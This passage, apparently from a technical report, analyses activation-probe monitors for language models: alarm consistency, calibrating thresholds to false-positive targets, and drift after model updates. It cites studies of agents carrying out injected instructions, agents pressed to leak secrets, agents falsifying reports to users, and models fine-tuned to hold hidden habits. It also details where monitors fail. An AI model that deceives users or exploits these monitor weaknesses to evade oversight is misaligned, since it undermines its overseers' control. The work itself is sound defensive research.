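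Decision consistency is how often two equivalent versions of a monitor make the same alarm decision. *A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments* (Brennan and Wan, 2004) defines it for exams with a pass mark. A candidate who would pass a fraction P of all equivalent exams gets the same result on two of them with probability P² + (1 − P)². Decision consistency is the average of this probability over candidates. For a monitor, P is the share of equally good probes that would flag a given conversation. If a fifth of them would, two probes both flag it 4% of the time and both leave it unflagged 64% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time.

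When alarms are rare, this measure looks excellent whatever the monitor does. Suppose the two monitors above each flag 1% of 100,000 harmless conversations:

| | Second monitor flags | Second monitor does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **First monitor flags** | 129 | 871 |
| **First monitor does not flag** | 871 | 98,129 |

The two monitors agree on 98,258 conversations, or 98.3%. But the second monitor flags only 129 of the 1,000 conversations the first one flags, about 13%. If the developer had deployed the second monitor instead, it would not have blocked most of the people the first one blocked.

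Any two monitors that each flag 1% of traffic must agree on at least 98% of it, even if they have no flags in common. The cut-score index Φ(λ) has a similar weakness. Exam standards are therefore no help here. *Conducting an objective structured clinical examination under COVID-restricted conditions*, an evaluation of a clinical exam for doctors, treats a decision consistency of 0.80 or more as a sign of reliable pass/fail decisions. Two random number generators that each flagged 1% of traffic would meet that standard. *Using Procedure Based on Item Response Theory to Evaluate Classification Consistency Indices* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2017) found that agreement in simulated exams was higher when the pass mark was far from most candidates' ability, and a monitor's threshold is much further out than a typical pass mark.

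### Cohen's kappa and the share of repeated flags

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two monitors that each flagged a random 1% of traffic would both flag 0.01% of it and both pass 98.01%, so they would agree on 98.02%. For the monitors in the table, kappa is κ = (0.9826 − 0.9802)/(1 − 0.9802) = 0.12, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When alarms are rare and both monitors flag the same share of traffic, kappa is almost the same as the share of repeated flags. Developers should report that share even if they also report kappa, because it is easier to explain.

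The same calculation applies to the illustrative monitor from the previous sections. Suppose the developer resets the threshold after each retraining so that every version flags 1% of harmless traffic. Two versions built with different instruction pairs and seeds then correlate at about Eρ², and if their scores are normally distributed, their alarms compare as follows:

| Design | Correlation | Overall agreement | Repeated flags | Kappa |
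|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 0.57 | 98.3% | 17% | 0.16 |
| One pair, ten seeds | 0.70 | 98.5% | 26% | 0.26 |
| Five pairs, two seeds | 0.88 | 99.0% | 50% | 0.49 |

With an Eρ² of 0.88, half of the monitor's false alarms would fall on different people after retraining, even though most psychologists would be satisfied with that reliability. For 80% of flags to repeat, the correlation would have to be about 0.98, which this monitor could reach only by averaging around 40 probes, each with its own pair and seed. If the threshold is fixed, the correlation to use is Φ. For a single probe, Φ is 0.50, which gives the 13% in the first example.

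These figures assume a normal distribution, which Brennan and Wan call "usually highly implausible" for exam scores. They use a bootstrap because candidates normally sit an exam only once. A developer can instead retrain the monitor and count how many flags repeat. The 200 interactions in the illustrative G study would be too few, since a 1% flag rate would produce about two flags. With stored activations for 10,000 harmless conversations, each version would raise about 100 flags, and an estimated repeat rate near 13% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The developer should count known harmful cases separately, because repeated flags are probably more common there, with more of the scores well above the threshold.

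### Choosing what an alarm counts against

A false-positive rate means little unless the developer states the alarm unit, such as a single step or a whole task. Suppose a monitor scores every step of an agent's task, flags 5% of harmless steps, and stops the task at the first alarm. If a harmless task has ten steps and alarms are independent across steps, the chance of finishing without an alarm is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, so the monitor stops 40.1% of such tasks. With 20 steps, it stops 64.2%.

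Steps in one task are seldom independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that for ten steps, the alarm rate per task could be as low as 5% if the alarms always fall on the same tasks, or as high as 50% if no task has more than one. More data on single steps cannot narrow this range, because the rate per task depends on how alarms cluster within tasks.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the effect in episodes where one agent guards a secret, such as a software access token, and another presses it for up to 20 rounds to reveal it. Before each response by the guarding agent, a probe reads the activation at the last token of its prompt. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls to the model in episodes where nobody asked for the secret. On test episodes with the open model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked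 the secret. But it also raised at least one alarm in 59% of the episodes in which the agent never gave in, which had a median of 23 calls. If alarms were independent, the expected share would be 69%, so clustering reduced it only a little.

Raghav then looked for a threshold at which the monitor would halt only about 5% of these harmless episodes. At that threshold it caught just 10 of the 38 leaks, and that result is optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes. With a threshold chosen on the training episodes, the monitor halted 29% of harmless test episodes instead of 5%. The original threshold may still suit a monitor that sends single calls to a reviewer, but would be a poor choice for one that shuts the agent down.

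If ten steps were independent, keeping the false-alarm rate per task at 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per step. It is safer not to assume independence and to set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task, because these maxima already reflect any clustering. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation for monitors that flag an output as soon as one step crosses the threshold, though its scores came from separate checking models rather than activations. With calibration on complete outputs, false alarms stayed within the target on mathematical solutions and on conversations with people trying to elicit harmful replies.

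### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

If we choose a threshold that 5% of a sample of harmless units exceed, the true false-positive rate can still be above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true rate was above 5% about half the time. A sample's scores can be slightly low or high by chance, and when they are low, the threshold is too low.

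A developer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is within the target needs a stricter rule. The strictest one that a sample allows is to put the threshold at the highest harmless score and raise an alarm only above it. The number of units this takes follows in three steps:

1. Call the target rate α, and consider the score that a share α of all harmless traffic exceeds. The threshold is too low only if it falls below that score.
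2. This happens only if every unit in the sample falls below it. One unit does so with probability 1 − α, and n independent units all do so with probability (1 − α)ⁿ.
3. For 95% confidence, (1 − α)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α).

For a 5% target, this gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, that the rate meets the target on average over possible samples. That requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most α.

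| Target false-positive rate | Harmless units for 95% confidence | Harmless units for the target to hold on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

The weaker guarantee needs less data, but it holds only on average across possible thresholds, and a deployment uses just one. With 19 units and a 5% target, the chance that the true rate is above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%.

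These are minimum sizes, and a larger sample allows a lower threshold that misses fewer harmful cases. If the developer uses the r-th highest score as the threshold, the true rate exceeds α only when fewer than r of the n units land in the top share α of traffic. The binomial formula gives that probability:

sum over j from 0 to r − 1 of C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from n. With 100 units and a 5% target, the probability is 3.7% for the second-highest score and 11.8% for the third-highest, so the developer must use the second-highest. With 59 units, the true false-positive rate averages only 1.7%, much stricter than the developer asked for. With 372 units, the developer can use the twelfth-highest score, and the average rises to 3.2%.

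Ordinary chat traffic provides thousands of harmless conversations, but complete agent tasks are harder to collect. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes a medical dataset with only 31 cases of a class that needed at least 59, and gets around this minimum by assuming a particular statistical model for the data. For a monitor, such a model would have to be accurate at the far end of the score distribution, where a small sample has almost no data to check it.

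### What the guarantee does not cover

The certificate does not show how well the monitor detects harmful cases. A monitor that returned random numbers could have a valid threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, but it would catch only about 1% of attacks.

It also applies to one fixed monitor. After retraining, the developer needs to recalibrate, and the retrained monitor may meet the same target but raise different alarms. Both monitors in the first table could have certified 1% thresholds and still share only 13% of their flags, so a developer has to measure decision consistency even when the false-positive rate is under control.

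The units must be independent, so 299 messages from 20 users do not count as 299 units. They must also come from the same distribution as the traffic the monitor will run on. A new product, a new type of user or an update to the model can break that assumption. Even if it holds, the guarantee covers only traffic as a whole, and the rate for one group of users may be much higher.

The 5% risk of a bad threshold applies to every calibration. If a company calibrates 20 monitors independently and each has the full 5% risk, there is a 64% chance that at least one exceeds its target.

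### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao's paper is the most thorough test so far of whether activation monitors with good AUROCs can also meet a false-alarm limit. It begins with an eight-field "Operational Validity Contract", which a developer fills in before testing. The table's right-hand column gives Gao's entries for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool-using agents come across malicious instructions hidden in the data they read.

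| Field | What the developer specifies | Entry for AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event to predict | The agent carries out the hidden instruction |
| Observability | What a competing text monitor may read | Everything visible up to the tool result with the instruction |
| Identity | Which cases must not appear in both training and test data | Cases built on the same user task |
| Timing | When the monitor reads activations | At the next request to the model, before it acts |
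| Unit | What an alarm counts against | One security case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | The baseline to beat | Word patterns, task details and forecasts by a larger language model |
| Calibration | The data and rule behind the threshold | Highest scores from 100 separate cases, with 95% confidence |
| Cost | Computation, review work and harm from wrong interventions | Reading activations cost almost nothing; Gao did not measure the rest |

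The contract prevents a developer from quietly changing the question after seeing the results. For example, a high AUROC over single attempts does not support a claim about whole cases. Gao distinguishes three levels of claim: that activations contain a usable signal, that they improve on a good text monitor, and that the complete alarm policy works.

Gao tested monitors in four settings, with thresholds for 5% and 10% false-positive rates. The other three settings covered high-stakes requests (using McKenzie and colleagues' data), refusals by the small model Llama 3.2 3B, and failures by a web agent in a benchmark called ST-WebAgentBench. These are the results for the main activation monitor in each:

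| Setting | Harmless units for calibration | AUROC | Detected / false positives, 5% target | Detected / false positives, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 50% / 1.0% | 65% / 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 72% / 1.8% | 78% / 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 5% / 0% | 53% / 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

None of the monitors reached the third level, for which Gao required 80% detection at both targets. That bar is arbitrary, but the AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench results would be inadequate under almost any other. In the first two settings, adding activations to text features raised detection at the 5% target from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals.

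On AgentDojo, Gao also tested a secondary monitor that averaged activations over the whole request. Its AUROC of 0.922 was the best in that setting, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the hidden instruction at least once. At the 10% threshold it detected four. It raised no false alarms at either threshold, so a lower threshold might have caught more cases, but the calibration data gave no basis for choosing one.

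The alarm unit probably explains part of this result. The AUROC compares individual attempts, while the threshold has to exceed the highest score among a case's safe attempts in nearly every case. The number of attempts per case also made a large difference to the baseline text monitor. At the 5% target, it detected 36% of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt per case and a recalibrated threshold, but only 5% of 38 with ten attempts. Gao presents the ten-attempt version as a stress test for systems that retry tasks, so the results do not apply to an agent that makes one attempt.

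With the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, the main activation monitor flagged safe attempts in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%), and the text monitor and the combined monitor each did so in 15 (20.0%). Gao calculated that 14 or more false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The distributions evidently differed, although both sets came from one benchmark and only their user tasks were different. Real traffic could easily change more than that. False-alarm rates also varied by task. At the 5% threshold, the text monitor's rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that used the messaging app Slack.

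**ST-WebAgentBench had too few harmless cases to set a threshold.** It supplied 23 independent harmless units for calibration, but a 5% target needs 59 and a 10% target needs 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention because listing a 0% false-positive rate would have made the monitor look flawless.

In the refusal setting, Gao found further evidence against choosing a monitor by AUROC. Training a probe specifically for false-positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% target from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This analysis was exploratory and used test data that Gao had already seen. A similar attempt at the 5% target reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

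The audit shows that the false-positive rate on new cases can be nearly double the target even when the developer follows a sound statistical procedure. It does not show how often activation monitors fail in general. Gao picked four very different tasks and used small models, and AgentDojo had only 38 unsafe cases, but the plan required 40.

### How quickly detection can fall

Detection can also collapse over a very small range of false-positive rates. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents carry out simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that might cause them to mislead the user. They replayed the transcripts of Google's Gemini agents through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. One probe was for detecting falsification, meaning reports that contradict what the agent had done or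 seen. A second detector raised an alarm for falsification, concealment or evasive wording.

| Detector | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe had an almost perfect AUROC, but tightening the false-positive rate from 2% to 1% reduced its detections from 21 to 7 out of 37. The percentages are rough with so few deceptive transcripts, but the same 37 appear in every column, so a change of sample doesn't explain the drop. A developer who chose the 2% threshold and then found that reviewers could handle only half as many alarms would lose two-thirds of the detections.

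Zhang, Yan and colleagues also count detections per task but false positives per turn, and tasks in the benchmark average 16 turns. They do not report how many harmless tasks would raise an alarm. If the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole tasks, as the sample sizes suggest, the share of harmless tasks flagged multiplied by the share of deceptive tasks missed cannot exceed 0.021. That caps the false-positive rate per task at about 2.6% in the first column and 4.9% in the second. In the third column, the probe detected 100% of deceptive tasks, so there is no cap, and it could also have flagged a large share of harmless tasks.

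## Retesting the monitor when the model is updated

A threshold calibrated on one checkpoint may be wrong for the next, because the same conversation produces different activations in an updated model. A company that updates the model may still leave the monitor's weights and threshold frozen. Two studies from 2026 tested frozen monitors on updated models. One mainly measured AUROC and the other mainly measured the false-positive rate, and they suggest different repairs.

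### Past updates are a poor guide to the next one

Because checkpoints are few and not a random sample, the average effect of past updates doesn't limit how large the next one's effect could be. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effects of several updates. For each one, they trained a probe for harmful requests on the old checkpoint, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new checkpoint. The table shows their results for three families of open models on one dataset. A ratio of 2 means that the false-positive rate doubled.

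| Model family | Update | False-positive rate, new/old |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Base model to first assistant version | 5.87 |
| OLMo 2 | First to second assistant version | 1.05 |
| OLMo 2 | Second to final version | 1.06 |
| Tülu 3 | First to second assistant version | 0.78 |
| Tülu 3 | Second to final version | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | Base model to Instruct v0.1 | 9.52 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 |

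The first Mistral update raised the false-positive rate more than ninefold, and the second cut it by about 95%. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 0.72, which looks like a mild fall only because the two changes partly cancel.

How much thresholds drift seems to depend on the kind of update. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent anonymous study, *The Base Case*, which found that thresholds drifted less when developers updated an existing assistant than when they turned a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant. But the second Mistral update was to an existing assistant, the kind that supposedly causes less drift.

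The same fine-tuning can weaken a probe much more on one model than on another. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two assistants on invented documents to give them hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. They then tested probes that had been fitted before the fine-tuning to distinguish real people and things from fictional ones. The average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B but only to 0.82 on Llama 3.3 70B. The fine-tuning was meant to change what the models believed, so some of the drop may reflect a real change in the models rather than a fault in the probes.

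### What quantization and fine-tuning do to AUROC

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, after twelve kinds of update. Some were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights called an adapter. A company can run the adapter alongside the model or merge it into the original weights. QLoRA trains an adapter on a model that is already quantized.

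Duan trained probes for four targets at six layers, using five subsamples of the training data. Some quantized versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 comparisons of AUROC before and after an update.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on method | 1.9% | 0% |
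| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning was clear in both models. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) gives minor support for the quantization result. It reports that quantizing Llama 3.1 8B to 8 or 4 bits changed the separation between concepts in the model's activations by at most 4.4%.

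The fine-tuning results come from four adapters on each of two models, measured many times over, so the evidence is narrower than the number of comparisons makes it look. The merged and unmerged adapters were the same ones, and they damaged almost exactly the same probes. The 43% describes those adapters and is not the chance that a company's next fine-tune will damage its monitor.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a refusal probe, which distinguishes requests a model should refuse from similar safe ones. Duan suggests that probes for personal data are fragile partly because some of the adapters were trained to remove such data from text. However, the refusal probe stayed fairly stable after fine-tuning on safety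 data, so training a behaviour does not always disrupt the probe that monitors it.

A small fall in AUROC can still matter at a strict threshold. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. (Duan built this dataset from matched templates, so the size of the loss may not carry over to real conversations.)

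After an update, a model's activations usually still contain the information a probe needs. In 42 comparisons, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The old probes had mostly failed because the relevant direction in activation space had changed.

Duan also tried to predict the damage from facts available before testing, such as the layer, the kind of update and the old probe's error rates. For a family of updates missing from the training data, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. For a model missing from the training data, the correlation was only slightly higher than the table's, at 0.67 compared with 0.64. A developer with dozens of monitors could use such predictions to decide which to test first, but Duan says they cannot replace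 the test.

### The false-positive rate can change when AUROC does not

Duan did not report how often a probe would flag harmless prompts if its threshold stayed the same. Shire and Kim measured this in 18 comparisons, covering 16 updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They averaged each result over five probe seeds and 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts into a set for choosing the threshold and a set for testing it. These are four of the 18:

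| Update | False-positive rate, new/old | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to Instruct v0.1 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | 2.25 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

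In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table's 17.4 is an average of ratios, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages. The 9.52 in the earlier table comes from a different dataset. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons, and none of the probes would count as damaged under Duan's criteria.

In all ten comparisons where the false-positive rate at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The second Mistral update had the opposite effect and halved the detection rate. A company that looked only at AUROC could not have detected either failure or told the two apart.

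It is less certain how common such failures are. Eight of the ten increases came from a first group of nine comparisons, all of which started from base models. Shire and Kim gave the assistants in this group plain text without the chat formatting used in a normal deployment. In the second group, mostly updates to existing assistants, the rate doubled in two of nine comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The input format also changed in the two comparisons where the rate doubled. When Shire and Kim instead read activations at the last position of the formatted prompt, neither of those rates doubled, and one fell by more than half. The effect of an update therefore depends on the details of the probe as well as on the model.

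Even with a looser threshold, set for a 5% false-positive rate, the rate rose or fell by at least a factor of two in six of the 18 comparisons.

The overall rate can also stay acceptable while the monitor flags many more borderline requests. After the Phi update, the rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged 2.18 times as many safe prompts from XSTest, which includes safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. People who write about security, medicine or crime would notice this increase.

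Developers should retest a monitor even after a brief update, because a short fine-tune can push its false-positive rate far above target. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on safety data and, separately, on general instructions. With one set of safety data, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target after only 25 training steps and about 10 times after 100. With general instructions, the rate never exceeded 1.6 times its target. Each result comes from a single training run.

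### How a shift in scores multiplies false alarms

If harmless scores have a normal distribution and the update leaves their spread unchanged, the rise to 15.12% implies a particular shift:

1. Before the update, 1.01% of harmless prompts reached the threshold, so it was 2.32 standard deviations above their mean score.
2. After the update, 15.12% reached it, so it was only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean.
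3. The mean therefore rose by 2.32 − 1.03 = 1.29 standard deviations.

If harmful and harmless scores rise by the same amount, AUROC does not change, as in the first section's example of a model update. The detection figures roughly fit this explanation. Under the same assumptions, a rise in detection from 39.6% to 79.1% means harmful scores rose by about 1.07 of their own standard deviations. This equals 1.29 harmless standard deviations if harmful scores are about 20% more spread out than harmless ones.

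Strict thresholds are sensitive to shifts in the scores because few harmless scores lie above them and many more lie just below. An upward shift of 0.27 standard deviations doubles a 1% false-positive rate, while doubling a 5% rate takes a shift of 0.36.

A shift alone is not the whole explanation. Moving every score by 1.29 standard deviations would multiply a 5% false-positive rate by about seven, but Shire and Kim observed a factor of about five. Their fuller model also allows the spread to change. It converts each old score x into a new one by

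new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. In the second group of updates, across several layers, this model came within a factor of 1.5 of the observed change in 90% of 63 cases, compared with 73% for a model with a shift alone. In the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved, the fuller model was that close in 17 and the simpler one in 9. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it explains a change after the fact and cannot forecast one.

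Averaging several probes may make the false positive rate at a frozen threshold more sensitive to an update. In the illustrative monitor from earlier sections, harmless scores have a standard deviation of 0.94 for one probe and 0.75 for the average of five instruction pairs with two seeds. Suppose an update raises every score by 0.5. A threshold that flagged 1% of harmless conversations before the update would now flag about 3.6% with the single probe and about 4.8% with the average, because the same shift is larger relative to the average's narrower spread. Averaging helps only if the update moves different probes in different directions, so that some of the changes cancel.

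### Detecting the change without new labels

A developer can measure the new false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many reach the old threshold. The developer already knows these prompts are harmless, so nobody has to label anything new.

Shire and Kim also tested a version that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores. If T is the threshold and Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution above z, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

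G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Suppose the scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a threshold of 2.33. If an update changes the mean to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the threshold is (2.33 − 0.4)/1.1 = 1.75 standard deviations above the new mean. About 4% of harmless prompts would reach it, so G is about 4. Shire and Kim's check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

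They compared several checks on 156 cases, using the first group of updates and probes at many layers. A case counted as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Rate estimated from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts that reach the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
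| Statistical test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting is the simplest method that works well, but the count should include enough prompts to give a precise estimate. If 10 of 1,000 stored prompts reach the threshold, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 50 of 5,000, it narrows to about 0.8% to 1.3%.

The table is somewhat unfair to the AUROC check because it defines damage by the false-positive rate, which AUROC does not measure. The three checks on harmless prompts miss any update that lowers only the scores of harmful prompts, because the harmless scores do not change. A developer therefore also needs a labelled set of harmful cases to measure detection.

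Comparing the two models' activations cannot replace either test. Shire and Kim compared the Llama 3 8B base model with its Llama 3.1 update, using a standard similarity measure that equals 1 when two models represent a set of prompts in the same way, apart from rotation and scale. The similarity was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled after the update.

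### Resetting the threshold

If the scores have shifted but their ranking has not, the developer can keep the probe's weights and change only the threshold. The developer scores the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and sets the threshold so that the share of prompts reaching it equals the target false-positive rate. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in each of the first nine comparisons, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The stricter sample-size rules from the previous section still apply if the developer wants high confidence that the true rate is below the target.

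Resetting the probe does not always restore its earlier level of detection. After the first Mistral update, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts on one dataset, down from 39.6%, and 62.6% on the other, down from 71.3%. In the remaining comparisons, detection was close to its earlier level or higher.

As with the original calibration, the stored prompts have to resemble real traffic. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), researchers moved activation probes between 20 subject areas without changing the model. The probes still ranked cases well, but a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate in one area gave a median rate of 7% in the others and more than 25% in the worst cases. Alpman and Altun (2026) found a similar problem in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* when they set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on harmless prompts from one dataset and tested it on XSTest's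 safe prompts. Probes carried over from another model flagged 31% of them, but probes trained on the new model still flagged 27%, so the choice of prompts caused most of the excess.

Stored prompts that people have checked are safer for resetting the threshold than recent live traffic, which contains an unknown share of harmful requests. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled prompts before and after the update. It worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both times, but failed when the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, because the extra harmful prompts filled the top ranks and pushed the threshold up. On one dataset, the false-positive rate then fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

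Changing the threshold cannot fix a monitor that ranks inputs badly. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the inputs changed but the model did not. Probes trained on one safety benchmark for models that read both images and text were tested on another. Resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of hazards on average. Even the best threshold chosen with the test labels raised this to no more than 15%, while probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%.

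### Realigning the activations

Duan repairs a damaged ranking by converting the new model's activations into something closer to the old model's. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation to its old counterpart. The monitor then applies A to every new activation before using the old probe.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, update, probe and layer. The probe did not need repair in 105 of them, and realignment met the study's standard for repair in the other 111. That standard is low, since the probe only has to recover half the lost AUROC or end above 0.70, but the actual results were much better. Probes for personal data returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The repair failed badly when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting the matrix, so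 correct pairing was essential.

A developer who realigns a monitor after a model update also needs to reset its threshold, because realignment can recover AUROC and still leave the false-positive rate off target. Shire and Kim realigned their probes and kept the old threshold in 27 comparisons, including nine fine-tunes of their own. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 when they realigned with a matrix fitted by ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, and in 13 when they used a pure rotation.

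A rotation seems a better default than a more flexible map for moving a probe from one model to another. Alpman and Altun compared several kinds of map for moving probes between unrelated models. More flexible maps matched the paired activations more closely, but probes moved with them worked less well. These maps shrank directions along which activations varied little in ordinary text, and some of those directions carried information the probes needed.

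### Probes that carry over to new models

Other studies are more optimistic. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's own assistant and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

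These probes still ranked prompts well on the reasoning models, but their false-positive rate rose, much as Shire and Kim found. At the default threshold, which Tsatsos had not tuned, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts from another benchmark on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

Tsatsos's results are harder to reconcile with Duan's frequent drops in AUROC after much smaller updates. The choice of test may explain part of the difference, because Duan's most stable probe was the one trained on XSTest. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* also used XSTest, and Shire and Kim cite average falls of 5 to 10 points there after LoRA fine-tuning. The probes also read different tokens. Duan used only the last token of the formatted prompt, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight and Shire and Kim averaged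 many more. Averaging may make a probe less sensitive to updates, but nobody has isolated that effect.

Some methods can transfer a probe even to an unrelated model. *Relative Representations* describes each example by the angles between its activation and those of several hundred reference examples. Any model can process the same reference examples, so a probe trained on these angles works with models of different sizes. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded chance, and they degraded less than ordinary probes after fine-tuning. But the method can fail without an obvious warning. Probes that predict correct mathematical answers had an AUROC of 0.52 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on that model.

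Alpman and Altun's rotations preserved 94% to 99.5% of above-chance AUROC on tasks where the label depends only on the prompt. They worked less well for sycophancy (the model changing its answer to agree with the user), where AUROC was 0.78 for probes trained on the target model and 0.71 for transferred probes. This was partly because the two models changed their answers on different prompts, so the correct labels differed. A company that monitors its model for deception has the same problem after an update, because labels for the old model's behaviour may be wrong for the new one.

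Feature-based detectors need the same tests. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues found that features learned from a base model remain relevant after fine-tuning, but their activity changes. A developer may be able to keep the old autoencoder, but has no reason to assume that the old threshold still works.

### A retest procedure

The evidence supports testing the monitor before each updated model goes live. A developer could do this in five steps.

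1. **Prepare the test material in advance.** Store several thousand harmless cases from real traffic, a separate set of borderline harmless cases and a labelled set of harmful ones. Keep the full text, because old scores and activations are not enough to test a new model. Keep these sets separate from the probe's training data, and protect both the stored cases and the update process from deliberate tampering, which can weaken a monitor in ways that routine checks miss.

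2. **Retest after any change to the weights or the input format.** This includes fine-tuning, new or merged adapters, new model versions and changes to the chat template or default system prompt. Quantization deserves at least a quick check, since Duan found a few large drops. A change of hardware alone is probably less urgent. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of GPU, the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3%.

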